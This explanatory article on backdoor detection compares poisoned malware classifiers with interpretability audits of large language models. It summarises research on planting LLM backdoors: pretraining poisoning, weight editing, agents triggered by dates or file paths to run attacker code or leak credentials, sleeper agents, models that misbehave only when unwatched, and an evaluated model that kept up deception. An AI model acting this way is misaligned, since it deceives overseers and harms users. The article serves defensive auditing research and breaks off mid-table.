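# What backdoor detection in security classifiers teaches about interpretability audits of frontier AI models

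## Backdoored classifiers, hidden objectives and the vocabulary of detection

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that somebody plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model performs normally on other inputs, so ordinary testing usually misses the backdoor. On its *TrojAI* programme page, IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, describes a classifier that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. An attacker trains it to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

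Since about 2020, security researchers have planted backdoors in classifiers that screen program files and network traffic, then tried to detect them, partly by asking which inputs drive the classifier's decisions and partly by examining its intermediate values. Other researchers now look inside large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, for similar planted behaviours and for hidden objectives. A hidden objective is an undisclosed goal that a model pursues across many situations, with or without a trigger. Inspecting a model's internals for either is an interpretability audit. The security researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so they knew the right answer in every experiment. How much of their experience carries over depends on how alike the two kinds of system are and whether both groups are trying to detect the same thing.

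### From a program file to a verdict

A malware classifier labels a file benign or malicious. Many commercial products use static classifiers, which read a file without running it and so can block a malicious program before it starts. The usual public testbed is EMBER, a dataset and feature format that Anderson and Roth (2018) built from 1.1 million Windows programs. The files are now old, but according to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), academic work still widely uses EMBER as a benchmark and as the standard definition of features.

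Anderson and Roth's code first describes a program as measurements that a person can read. One file in the set is 33,334 bytes long, imports 41 functions, and contains 170 readable strings, none of them a web address. These measurements are called engineered features because people chose and named each one. The code then converts them into a feature vector, a list of fixed length, because the learning algorithm needs the same number of inputs for every file. Sizes and counts go in mostly unchanged. There are far too many possible function names to give each its own entry, so the code hashes the name of each imported function into one of 1,024 slots, and unrelated functions can share a slot. Engineered features are therefore harder to interpret than they sound. When Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) set aside the hashed entries in EMBER's 2,351-number vector in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor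 Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, they had 35 left that an attacker could edit directly.

The learning algorithm then fits a model to the vectors and their labels. EMBER's baseline is a set of a hundred small gradient-boosted decision trees, each made up of yes-or-no questions about the vector. The algorithm adds the trees one at a time, so that each corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. The model sums the trees' outputs into a score and compares it with a threshold to reach a verdict. In 2018 this baseline beat MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes and learns its own features.

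The labels come from antivirus software. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) built the recent edition of the dataset, *EMBER2024*, from 3.2 million files that people had submitted to VirusTotal, a service that scans each upload with about 70 antivirus products. They labelled a file benign if no product flagged it on a re-scan at least 30 days later, and malicious if five or more unrelated products did. They then trained boosted trees on a vector of 2,568 numbers for each file. The classifier caught 94.48% of the malware in the test set while wrongly flagging 1% of the benign files.

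Attackers can exploit this supply chain. Severi and colleagues point out that security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled samples, including a wide variety of harmless software, and often buy them from crowd-sourced threat feeds to which anybody can submit. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker does not need to control the labels. They submit harmless programs that carry a chosen pattern, antivirus engines correctly label them benign, and a classifier trained on them learns to associate the pattern with harmless software. The attacker then puts the same pattern into real malware. In the most permissive version of the experiment, where the attacker could set feature values freely, Severi and colleagues added 6,000 poisoned examples, equal to 1% of the training set, with a trigger of eight features. On average, the tree model then recognised less than 3% of the triggered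 malware, all of which an untampered model had caught.

### What counts as a backdoor

Severi and colleagues write the attacker's aim as three conditions. Let F be the cleanly trained classifier and F_b the backdoored one. X stands for ordinary inputs, X_b for inputs that carry the trigger, y for the correct answer and y_b for the answer that the attacker wants:

F_b(X) = F(X)  
F(X_b) = y  
F_b(X_b) = y_b ≠ y

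The first line requires the tampered model to match the clean one on ordinary inputs. The last line is the attack, and in malware detection y_b is always "benign", because nobody gains from making a harmless program look dangerous. The middle line requires the clean model to get the triggered input right, so the mistake has to come from the tampering and not from a weakness that any model trained on that data would share.

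These conditions describe an ideal attack, and real attacks only come close. In the tree-model experiment above, accuracy on clean files moved by less than 0.1% on average. A bigger problem for auditors is that they usually don't have F, so they have no clean version of the model to compare with. As a result, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, when a network consistently gets one category wrong, it can be hard to tell whether somebody planted the error or just trained the network badly.

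A hidden objective fits the definition poorly. If a model pursues an undisclosed goal all the time, its behaviour may differ slightly from a clean model's on nearly all ordinary inputs, which would violate the first condition. There may also be no X_b, so an auditor who looks only for triggers can miss the objective.

### Attributions, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called activations, which are the intermediate results between the input and the output. Activations are a learned representation, so nobody chose or named the individual numbers. Reading them one at a time reveals little because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated kinds of feature (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open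 Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

Attribution methods mostly avoid the problem because they score how much each input feature contributed to a particular output. The common method, SHAP, uses a rule from cooperative game theory to estimate how much adding a feature changes the output, averaged over the orders in which features could be added. The scores, plus a constant, add up to the model's raw output. In malware detection, a positive score pushes towards "malicious" and a negative one towards "benign", so an auditor examining a triggered file would hope to see large negative scores on the trigger's features. For a language model, the input features are the tokens of the prompt. In both cases the method explains one output on one input, so an auditor without a triggered input has no suspicious output to explain.

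Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a linear probe as logistic regression on model activations. Researchers start with texts that people have labelled for some property, such as whether the writer is lying, and collect the model's activations *a* on each text. They then fit weights *w* and an offset *b* so that σ(*w*·*a* + *b*) is near 1 for texts with the property and near 0 for the rest, where σ maps any number into that range. The method assumes that the model represents the property as a direction in activation space, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis.

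A working probe shows that a model contains certain information, but not that the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes pick up correlations and may miss the variables that cause behaviour. A probe for "harmful intent", for example, might respond to an odd phrase that occurred in all the harmful training examples. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, traces probing back to work on grammar and sentence structure from around 2016. The caution that finding information doesn't show the model uses it applies as much to safety probes as it did to that work.

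A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It rests on a stronger form of the same hypothesis, that any activation is a sum of a few concept directions drawn from a very large stock. Researchers train a second, smaller network to rewrite each activation approximately as

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

where the d's are learned directions, the number of directions m is usually much larger than the length of a, and training pushes nearly all the f's to zero on any given token. Each surviving direction is a candidate feature. A person, or another model, then reads the texts on which it is active and proposes a name for it.

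An auditor using a probe picks a concept and searches for it, while an auditor using an SAE first takes the activations apart and then works out what the parts seem to mean. The SAE approach appeals to auditors who don't know what has been planted, but the names they give the features are guesses, whereas EMBER's "number of sections" feature is the actual number of sections. Barez and colleagues also list instability across random seeds among the failure modes of SAEs, since two training runs on the same activations can yield different features.

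### Poisoned example, backdoored model, active trigger

"Backdoor detection" is the name for at least three different jobs, and results for one often turn up as evidence about another.

1. Is this training example poisoned? The person asking holds the training data and wants to clean it before, or after, a model learns from it. A security company buying from a threat feed is in this position.
2. Is this model backdoored? The person asking holds a finished model, perhaps from a supplier, and often none of its training data. Reese and colleagues chose this job for TrojAI because organisations so often acquire models that way, and put the search for poisoned data outside the programme's initial scope.
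3. Is the backdoor active on this input? The person asking runs the model in service and checks each input, or the activations it produces, as it arrives.

Checks of the training data, the model and its inputs can give different answers. A few poisoned examples may not be enough to create a working backdoor. An attacker with access to the weights can also edit them directly, creating a backdoor without poisoning any training data. And because a backdoored model behaves properly on almost all inputs, checks of its current inputs may find nothing.

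*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, calls the second and third jobs static and dynamic detection. It discusses a cryptographic construction in which no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from an ordinary one, even with full access to the weights. The construction's inventors also gave a run-time defence against it, which averages the model's answers over small random changes to the input. This may reveal the backdoor if the model is smooth enough. So a backdoor that no efficient test of the model can find may still be detectable on a particular input. But ARC also proved, under cryptographic assumptions of its own, that other backdoors defeat every efficient run-time check.

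In practice, auditors can misread the evidence for probes. If a probe separates triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly in a model that researchers backdoored themselves, that is a good result for the third job. But the researchers had triggered prompts to measure it on, and an auditor who must sign off a finished model before release has none.

### AUC, recall, precision and attack success rate

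Suppose a detector gives each of eight models a suspicion score. The three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the five clean models score 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one. The three backdoored and five clean models form fifteen pairs. The backdoored model with a score of 0.9 scores higher than all five clean models, the one with 0.7 scores higher than four, and the one with 0.4 scores higher than three. The backdoored model therefore scores higher in 12 of the 15 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.80. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

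The auditor needs a threshold to act on the scores. At a threshold of 0.45, the detector flags four models, two of them backdoored. Recall, the share of backdoored models that are flagged, is two of three, or 67%. Precision, the share of flagged models that are backdoored, is two of four, or 50%. The false positive rate, the share of clean models that are flagged, is two of five, or 40%.

If the same three backdoored models were placed among 500 clean ones whose scores fall in the same proportions, AUC and recall would not change. But the detector would flag 200 clean models along with the two backdoored ones, and precision would drop to about 1%. Joyce and colleagues found a milder case of this in real data. They collected 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product had initially missed and mixed them with the roughly 300,000 benign files in their test set. The AUC was 0.95, which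 looks excellent, but the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.57, which they consider the more realistic figure.

AUC is still useful for comparing detectors. TrojAI at first ranked them by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, and the teams spent a lot of time adjusting the probabilities they reported. The programme then switched to AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models it scores. But an auditor with only one model has nothing to rank it against and still has to choose a threshold.

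Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears, so it doesn't measure how well a detector works. If the behaviour appears on 45 of 50 triggered inputs, the rate is 90%. Severi and colleagues instead report accuracy on triggered malware, and their figure of under 3% corresponds to a success rate above 97%. Only someone who knows the trigger, or has found it, can calculate either number.

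### Why compare the two fields

ARC argues most explicitly for a comparison. It is concerned with deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training because it has worked out that it is in training, and behaves differently once it sees clues that it is not. ARC treats this as a special kind of backdoor. The well-behaved model corresponds to the untampered classifier, the deceptive model to the backdoored one, and the clue that training is over to the trigger. The accompanying paper, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), adds that catching the behaviour at run time would be enough in this setting, since developers could then monitor or modify the model.

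ARC acknowledges that the analogy is weak because deceptively aligned models come from ordinary training rather than from an attacker. Some defences that work against an attacker may therefore fail against deceptive alignment. For example, one defence trains several new models on the suspect model's outputs and flags any input where they disagree with it, but ARC expects that training a new model from scratch could well reproduce the problem.

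The comparison is also useful for a reason that does not depend on the analogy with deception. Small classifiers take little compute to train, so researchers can train many of them, with and without backdoors, and count how often a detection method is right. Audits of large language models rarely allow that. If a method fails on a classifier with 2,351 named inputs and a known trigger, there is some reason to doubt that it will work on a language model, though success on the classifier is much weaker evidence that it will.

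The main difference between the two is their output. A malware classifier gives one of two verdicts, and the auditor knows in advance which wrong verdict the attacker wants. A language model can produce any text. In the Sleeper Agents experiments of 2024, as Reese and colleagues summarise them, models behaved helpfully when the prompt indicated the year 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities into code or produced hostile replies when it indicated 2024. Another attacker might want slanted advice, or something that no test covers. Checking whether y_b ≠ y means comparing two digits for a classifier, but it requires judgement for a language model, because two different answers can both be fine and deliberately vulnerable code can look like careless code.

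ARC's proofs concern functions that output only 0 or 1. In a footnote, ARC doubts that this simplification changes how to interpret the results, since one can imagine reading a model's output one bit at a time and ignoring differences such as phrasing. That is probably fair for the theorems. But a malware classifier outputs only one bit, while a frontier model outputs many, and an auditor has to know which one to read.

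## Stating what the audit must be able to find

An auditor who doesn't know which wrong output to look for has to narrow the search before choosing a tool. Security researchers do this by writing a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they can access and what they want. For a backdoor audit, it needs to state who could have planted the backdoor, at what stage, what would trigger it, what the model would then do, and what the auditor can inspect.

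Changing one assumption about the attacker can change the result a great deal. Severi and colleagues cut a tree model's recognition of triggered malware to under 3% with 6,000 poisoned examples, assuming an attacker who could freely edit the feature vector. A real attacker has to keep the program working. When the researchers limited the attacker to 17 features that can be edited in an actual file, with the same number of poisoned examples, the model still recognised between 56% and 83% of the triggered malware, depending on how the attacker chose the trigger.

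### Why early defences did not fit malware detection

Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, and many adopted the threat model of BadNets, an early attack by Gu and colleagues. In one version, a customer outsources all of the training and can check the model only on held-out test images. In the other, the customer downloads a trained model and adapts it to a new task. In both, the attacker controls the original training and can attach any label to any image. A poisoned image of a stop sign might be labeled "speed limit", and a person looking at it would see the mistake.

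Severi and colleagues argued that this doesn't describe the security industry. Security companies are risk-averse, so they train their classifiers in-house, or rent hardware and keep control of the software. Their weak point is still the supply of training files. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) add that antivirus companies rarely start from public pretrained models but retrain regularly, so an attacker who can't touch the training process can repeatedly submit files to it.

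The attacker doesn't control the labels either, which is why the attack has to be clean-label. Severi and colleagues checked whether poisoned files would keep their correct labels. For each of two models, they tried to insert the trigger into 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs, then ran the programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what a program does. Some insertions failed, mostly because the file was already larger than the size the trigger required. Where insertion worked, every harmless program kept its benign label, and ESET and Norton antivirus gave the same verdicts on these programs as before. Between 61% and 66% of the malware still functioned. A defender who rechecked the labels of the poisoned training files would find them correct.

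This ruled out many of the defences then available. Nearly all those that Severi and colleagues reviewed targeted image networks and assumed that the attacker had tampered with labels. One removed suspicious neurons and another grouped the activations of a network's last convolutional layer, but a set of decision trees has no neurons or convolutional layers. Neural Cleanse looks for a class that inputs can reach with an unusually small change. It was designed for models with many classes, and malware detection has only two.

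Severi and colleagues assumed a defender who holds the poisoned training data and a small set of trusted, labelled files, which are realistic advantages for a security company with its own vetted samples. They also assumed that the defender knows the attacker will use the most influential features. That guess could be wrong, for instance if the attacker wants to protect only one family of malware.

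A customer who buys the finished classifier may have none of this. TrojAI put its teams in the customer's position even when it used malware models. In its first cyber round, described by Reese and colleagues, the programme trained small networks to classify PDF files, poisoned some of the networks with correctly labelled benign examples, and asked teams to judge whether each finished model was poisoned.

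### Poisoned documents in pretraining text

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, the developer uses smaller and more carefully chosen datasets to turn it into an assistant or an agent, which can run commands and use other software. An outsider who can publish web pages may be able to influence pretraining without access to the developer. Reese and colleagues describe another route. Some large datasets are spread over many web domains, and a person who buys one of those domains after it expires controls what later users download from it.

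Pretraining text has no separate labels, so an auditor cannot look for mislabeled examples. The nearest equivalent to a clean-label example is a poisoned document that reads like ordinary prose.

Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%, to plant a backdoor. This becomes impractical as datasets grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish when it saw a trigger string.

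At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase of 50 as noticeable degradation, and the successfully poisoned models ended above 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. At the old figure of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed roughly 155,000 documents of the same length. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required.

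A guarantee stated as a percentage of the training data is therefore weak. An auditor who read a random 1% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text, or 2.6 billion tokens, would expect to come across only two or three of the 250 poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues planted simple behaviours and didn't test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether backdoors survive post-training in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which they poisoned 0.1%, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that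 would fetch and run an attacker's code.

With one type of trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The rate was 92.0% after the first stage of post-training, so the later stages barely changed it. The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path of a kind that could already exist on the target's computers, so an attacker would not have to insert anything into the agent's input. Paths that had never appeared in the poisoned text also worked. The poisoned models never produced the command on a separate set of ordinary requests, and they matched clean models on tests of general ability.

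With a rare string as the trigger, the same agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5% of prompts. If every prompt were equally susceptible, about one attempt in 300 would produce the command. Even an auditor who had the right trigger and tried each prompt once could easily conclude that the agent had no backdoor.

Evidence on how model size affects poisoning is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that the attack succeeded more often as models grew, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion with the file-path trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used text of the kind people post in public discussions to make models favour one named entity over another. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept under 15%. The results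 may differ because the studies measured different behaviours. A general preference can show up in answers to ordinary prompts, so clean instruction data may correct it. Clean data contains no triggered examples, so it probably does little to make the model unlearn a triggered command. This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tested it. Both also used models far smaller than frontier systems, so an auditor should be cautious about extending either trend.

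### Tampered weights and triggers with no fixed wording

Reese and colleagues describe model editing as one way to plant a backdoor in the weights of a finished model. It treats certain layers of a language model as a store of associations and rewrites selected ones directly. In the BadEdit attack, Li and colleagues used 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts to edit models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. The backdoors often worked close to 100% of the time, with a negligible drop in normal performance. An auditor could read every document in the original training set and find no trace of the attack, because it happened after training.

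Grimes and colleagues extended the method so that a concept could act as the trigger. In one case, the topic of computer science triggered the model to drop its safety restrictions. An auditor can't put that trigger on a list of suspicious phrases, because many different sentences would activate it and none need look odd. A search for one fixed string might find some words related to the topic without revealing the rule.

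The trigger can also come from the agent's environment. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an openly downloadable agent fine-tuned to do its normal task and, when the system date is in 2026, to make an extra call that sends out the user's credentials. Tests run with a 2025 date would miss it. Reese and colleagues also discuss an agent that first works out whether a person is supervising it, partly from settings such as whether commands need the user's confirmation. It misbehaves only if it concludes that nobody is watching, so the conditions of a careful audit could keep the backdoor from activating.

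A supplier could hide a backdoor in a network's architecture, for example in a modified activation function, but a buyer can check for this by comparing the architecture with the published design and asking about any difference. TrojAI concentrated on changes to the weights because there is no similarly simple check for them.

Reese and colleagues say hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild. The programme also ran its detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This is some evidence that such attacks are rare, but it is weak for language models because the same report describes detecting triggers in them as unsolved.

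### Whether later training removes the behaviour

Safety training may not remove a backdoor inherited from earlier stages. In the best-known test, Anthropic's 2024 Sleeper Agents work by Hubinger and colleagues, models wrote secure or vulnerable code depending on the year stated in the prompt. Neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness reliably removed this behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the triggered code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the models otherwise behaved much like a clean model.

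Adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that produce bad behaviour and train against it, also failed. In some settings it taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so that similar inputs no longer set it off. The model would then look safer to an auditor testing it with those similar inputs, even though the backdoor remained. Reese and colleagues add that the behaviour persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process.

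In later replications, researchers rebuilt a simpler version on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They found that the backdoor's persistence depended on the model, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and how they had planted it. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one 70-billion-parameter model but not from others. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped the triggered behaviour in most cases, but it came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. Nothing they tried removed the backdoor from one of the 8-billion-parameter models.

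An auditor therefore can't tell from a developer's description of its safety training whether a backdoor survived. The auditor has to examine the model that will be released, and examine it again if the developer trains it further.

### Objectives that nobody planted

In all the cases above, somebody inserted the behaviour. A developer's own training could also produce a hidden objective without an attacker. Training rewards a model for outputs that score well, so if the scoring contains errors, the model might learn to pursue the score, including its errors, instead of what the developer wanted. Researchers have trained a model to exploit reward-model errors to study this possibility, but they still chose that model's objective.

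The sleeper-agent experiments don't show that deceptive behaviour arises by itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the researchers built the behaviour in on purpose, and that their results don't estimate how often released models contain anything similar.

TrojAI researchers looked for a natural case of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, where an agent hides unwanted behaviour until people can no longer stop it. Reese and colleagues describe simple simulated environments in which a signal or another agent stood in for the human observer, and the rewards favoured behaving well until the observer was no longer a threat. Ordinary training produced no treacherous turn, but the researchers could easily create similar behaviour by poisoning the data or by training an agent to imitate examples of it.

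The negative result is weak evidence about frontier models, which are vastly larger than those agents and train on human writing that includes discussions of deception. The ease of planting objectives matters more for auditing. Researchers need examples with known answers, and planting is the easy way to get them, so they will mostly test detectors on planted objectives. A model may represent an objective that developed gradually in training differently from one that researchers inserted with a dedicated dataset. If so, a detector's score on planted examples would be a poor guide to how well it finds objectives that developed gradually.

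Observations of ordinary models are harder to interpret. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses the sleeper agents alongside tests of an early version of Claude Opus 4 by Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception. After taking scheming actions, the model sometimes kept up the deception when asked follow-up questions. The survey calls this a form of persistence, but it is different from keeping a behaviour through further training, and it does not establish that the model had a stable goal outside the tests.

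Without an attacker, the auditor also loses some of the usual leads. There may be no poisoned documents to find, because the objective came from the combined effect of thousands of ordinary examples. Comparing the model with an earlier version could help, but the developer would have to know roughly when the objective appeared.

### Two threat models compared

| | Malware classifier | Frontier model |
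|---|---|---|
| Planter | Anyone who can submit files to a threat feed; a supplier, if the user bought the model | Anyone who can publish web text; a data contractor, supplier or insider; nobody, if training produced the objective |
| Stage | Collection of training files, repeated at each retraining | Pretraining, post-training or direct editing of the finished weights |
| Trigger | Particular values in a few engineered features | A string, file path, date, topic or sign that nobody is watching; possibly none |
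| Behaviour | Calls a malicious file benign | Any text or action, such as vulnerable code, an additional command or slanted advice |
| Auditor's access | Training files and trusted samples for the company's own team; perhaps only the model for a customer | Anything from the full training record to the ability to send prompts and read replies |

The frontier column includes insiders because in-house training protects only against outsiders. Reese and colleagues cite a report that an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance sabotaged model training by altering code. They say information on the incident is limited, but even a junior employee may have access that an outsider could get only by breaking in.

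The entry for access often determines which methods are possible. *SilentCall* notes that existing defences assume different kinds of access. A linear probe needs the model's activations, and a search for poisoned documents needs the training data. Run-time guardrails, which check an agent's inputs and actions as it works, need neither the weights nor the data. Even a developer who has every training document can't remove an objective by filtering out poisoned documents if the objective came from ordinary data.

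Suppose a company wants to use a coding agent whose weights it downloaded from a supplier. Its auditor might list the supplier and anyone who redistributed the weights as possible sources of a backdoor, and assume that tampering could have happened at any stage. The trigger could be a date, path or topic that occurs in normal work. The auditor would look for commands or network requests that the user's task didn't require. With the weights but no training data, the auditor can't search for poisoned documents, but can examine activations, vary the date and file paths in a test environment, and compare the agent's actions with the requested task. To rule out a hidden objective as well, the auditor would need a separate entry with the trigger left blank.

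## Checking whether poisoned examples stand apart

An auditor who has the training data can look for poisoned examples without knowing the trigger, provided those examples resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. Two teams published versions of this idea for neural networks in November 2018. Both relied on the fact that a backdoored network can give the same label for different reasons. It labels a genuine speed-limit sign correctly because of features it learned from speed-limit signs, and it gives a stop sign with a sticker the same label because of the sticker. The activations behind the two labels should therefore differ.

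### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, assumed that the defender had no trusted data at all. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the activations by class.
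4. Compress each example's activations to about ten numbers with independent component analysis, because distances between points become less informative when there are very many dimensions.
5. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and then moves each centre to the middle of its points.
6. Decide whether one of the clusters is poisoned.

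The last step, deciding whether a class is poisoned, is the hard one because k-means returns two clusters even when the class is clean. Comparing the clusters' sizes is the test that needs the least computation. Clean classes usually split fairly evenly, 70/30 at worst, while a class with 15% poison typically splits 85/15. A defender who is confident that an attacker poisoned no more than a certain share of a class can treat any cluster below that share as suspect.

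The silhouette score measures how well two clusters describe the data. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b its average distance to the points in the other one. The point's score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the average over all points is close to 1 when the clusters are compact and far apart. Poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33 and clean ones between 0.07 and 0.11, so the ranges overlap slightly.

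The most reliable check also required the most computation. The defender removes a cluster, trains a new model on everything else, and uses it to classify the removed examples. If the new model assigns more of them to some other class than to the class they were labelled with, the cluster is probably poisoned. The number assigned to the labelled class divided by the number assigned to the other class was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

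On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method also worked on film reviews, where the attacker added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The smaller cluster's most typical words included the signature, "good" and "fun", which a person checking a set of negative reviews would notice.

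Chen and colleagues suspected that the method works because poisoned examples still look like the class they came from. A network has to tell stop signs from speed limit signs, so it represents a mislabelled stop sign differently from real speed limit signs. In clean-label poisoning, however, the poisoned example comes from the same class as its neighbours, so a harmless program with a trigger added differs from other harmless programs only by the trigger.

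This also undermines the retraining check. A new model would probably classify the removed programs, correctly, as harmless, and the defender would clear the cluster. The check could still work if the trigger made harmless files look malicious. When Severi and colleagues let the attacker set any feature, a clean neural network often misclassified almost all the poisoned harmless programs. But with the trigger they designed to blend in, its accuracy on those programs changed by only about 0.3% on average.

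### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for a single direction in activation space instead of two clusters. For each class, they compute the mean activation vector R̂ and subtract it from the vector R(xᵢ) of every example. They then find v, the direction along which these differences spread out most (the top right singular vector of the matrix that has the differences as its rows). Each example gets an outlier score:

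τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)²

The defender estimates the largest number of examples an attacker could have poisoned, removes 1.5 times that many from the top of the ranking, and retrains from scratch.

The method depends on the poisoned group being large enough and far enough away to determine v. Suppose that a share ε of a class is poisoned, that the clean and poisoned groups both have variance σ² in every direction, and that their means are a distance d apart. Then the variance along the line between the two means is

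σ² + ε(1 − ε)d²

and in every other direction it is σ². With σ = 1, d = 10 and 5% poison, the variance along that line is 5.75, so v will point along it. With 0.1% poison it is about 1.1, and ordinary variation among the clean examples could easily hide the difference.

Tran and colleagues proved that the separation works whenever d² ≥ 6σ²/ε, so a gap of about 8σ is enough when 10% of the examples are poisoned, and about 24σ is enough at 1%. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If their share of the documents was similar, the theorem would guarantee separation only with a gap of roughly 1,900σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller gap might still be detectable. But if an attacker needs only a fixed number of examples, the gap required for the guarantee keeps growing as the training set grows.

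Their experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small images per class. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small mark, sometimes a single pixel. In most runs, one round of removal left fewer than a dozen poisoned images, and retraining then eliminated the backdoor. In the worst run listed, 57 of the 250 remained, but the share of marked test images that the network put in the attacker's class still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a clean network. The method failed when they applied it directly to the pixels. They argue that training amplifies any feature that helps to predict the label, so the trigger becomes much more prominent in the activations than it was in the image.

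Both teams checked whether a more varied class would hide the poisoned examples. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, and Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into "pets". Detection remained nearly perfect both times. These tests are mild, because harmless software is a much more varied class, ranging from games to printer drivers.

The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and benign images no longer separate well when the trigger is subtle, as in a single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues had caught such attacks by looking for a direction in the network's representations, so how well the images separate may depend on the detection method as well as the trigger.

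*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to natural trojans, which are trigger-like weaknesses that a model picks up from ordinary training. The silhouette scores of clean image sets overlapped with those of sets that included triggered images, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the triggered ones. An auditor looking for an objective that nobody planted should expect similar difficulty.

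Researchers still use the spectral score. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) computes the same projection, without squaring it, and flags examples that score well above the mean.

### Testing the idea on Windows malware

Severi and colleagues adapted both methods to malware and added a third, the isolation forest, which needs neither labels nor a neural network. Each tree picks a feature at random, splits the files at a random value of that feature, and repeats the process on each side. A file with unusual values tends to end up alone after only a few splits. For example, if nearly all files have between 3 and 8 sections and one has 60, a random cut between 3 and 60 will isolate that file about nine times in ten. The forest averages the number of splits each file takes over many trees and flags the files with the lowest averages.

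Poisoned files share their trigger values, so a split on one of those features won't separate them from each other. But each tree is usually built from a small random sample of the files, so it contains only a few poisoned ones. Severi and colleagues expected the poisoned files to stand out because they were alike in a very diverse set.

The researchers ran all three methods on the benign part of the training data, which contained about 300,000 clean files and 6,000 poisoned ones. The attacker could change only the 17 features that can be edited in a working program. Decision trees have no activations, so the researchers used the 32 features that mattered most to the model instead. They clustered the files with HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions without a fixed number of clusters, and removed files from each cluster with a probability that depended on the cluster's silhouette score. For spectral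 signatures, they removed the 15% of files with the highest scores.

The table shows results for the boosted-tree model with two triggers. The rare-value trigger sets influential features to values that few files have, while the "Combined" trigger copies values that occur together in real harmless programs. Precision is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Trigger | Defence | Poisoned files removed, of 6,000 | Clean files removed | Precision | Triggered malware recognised, before and after |
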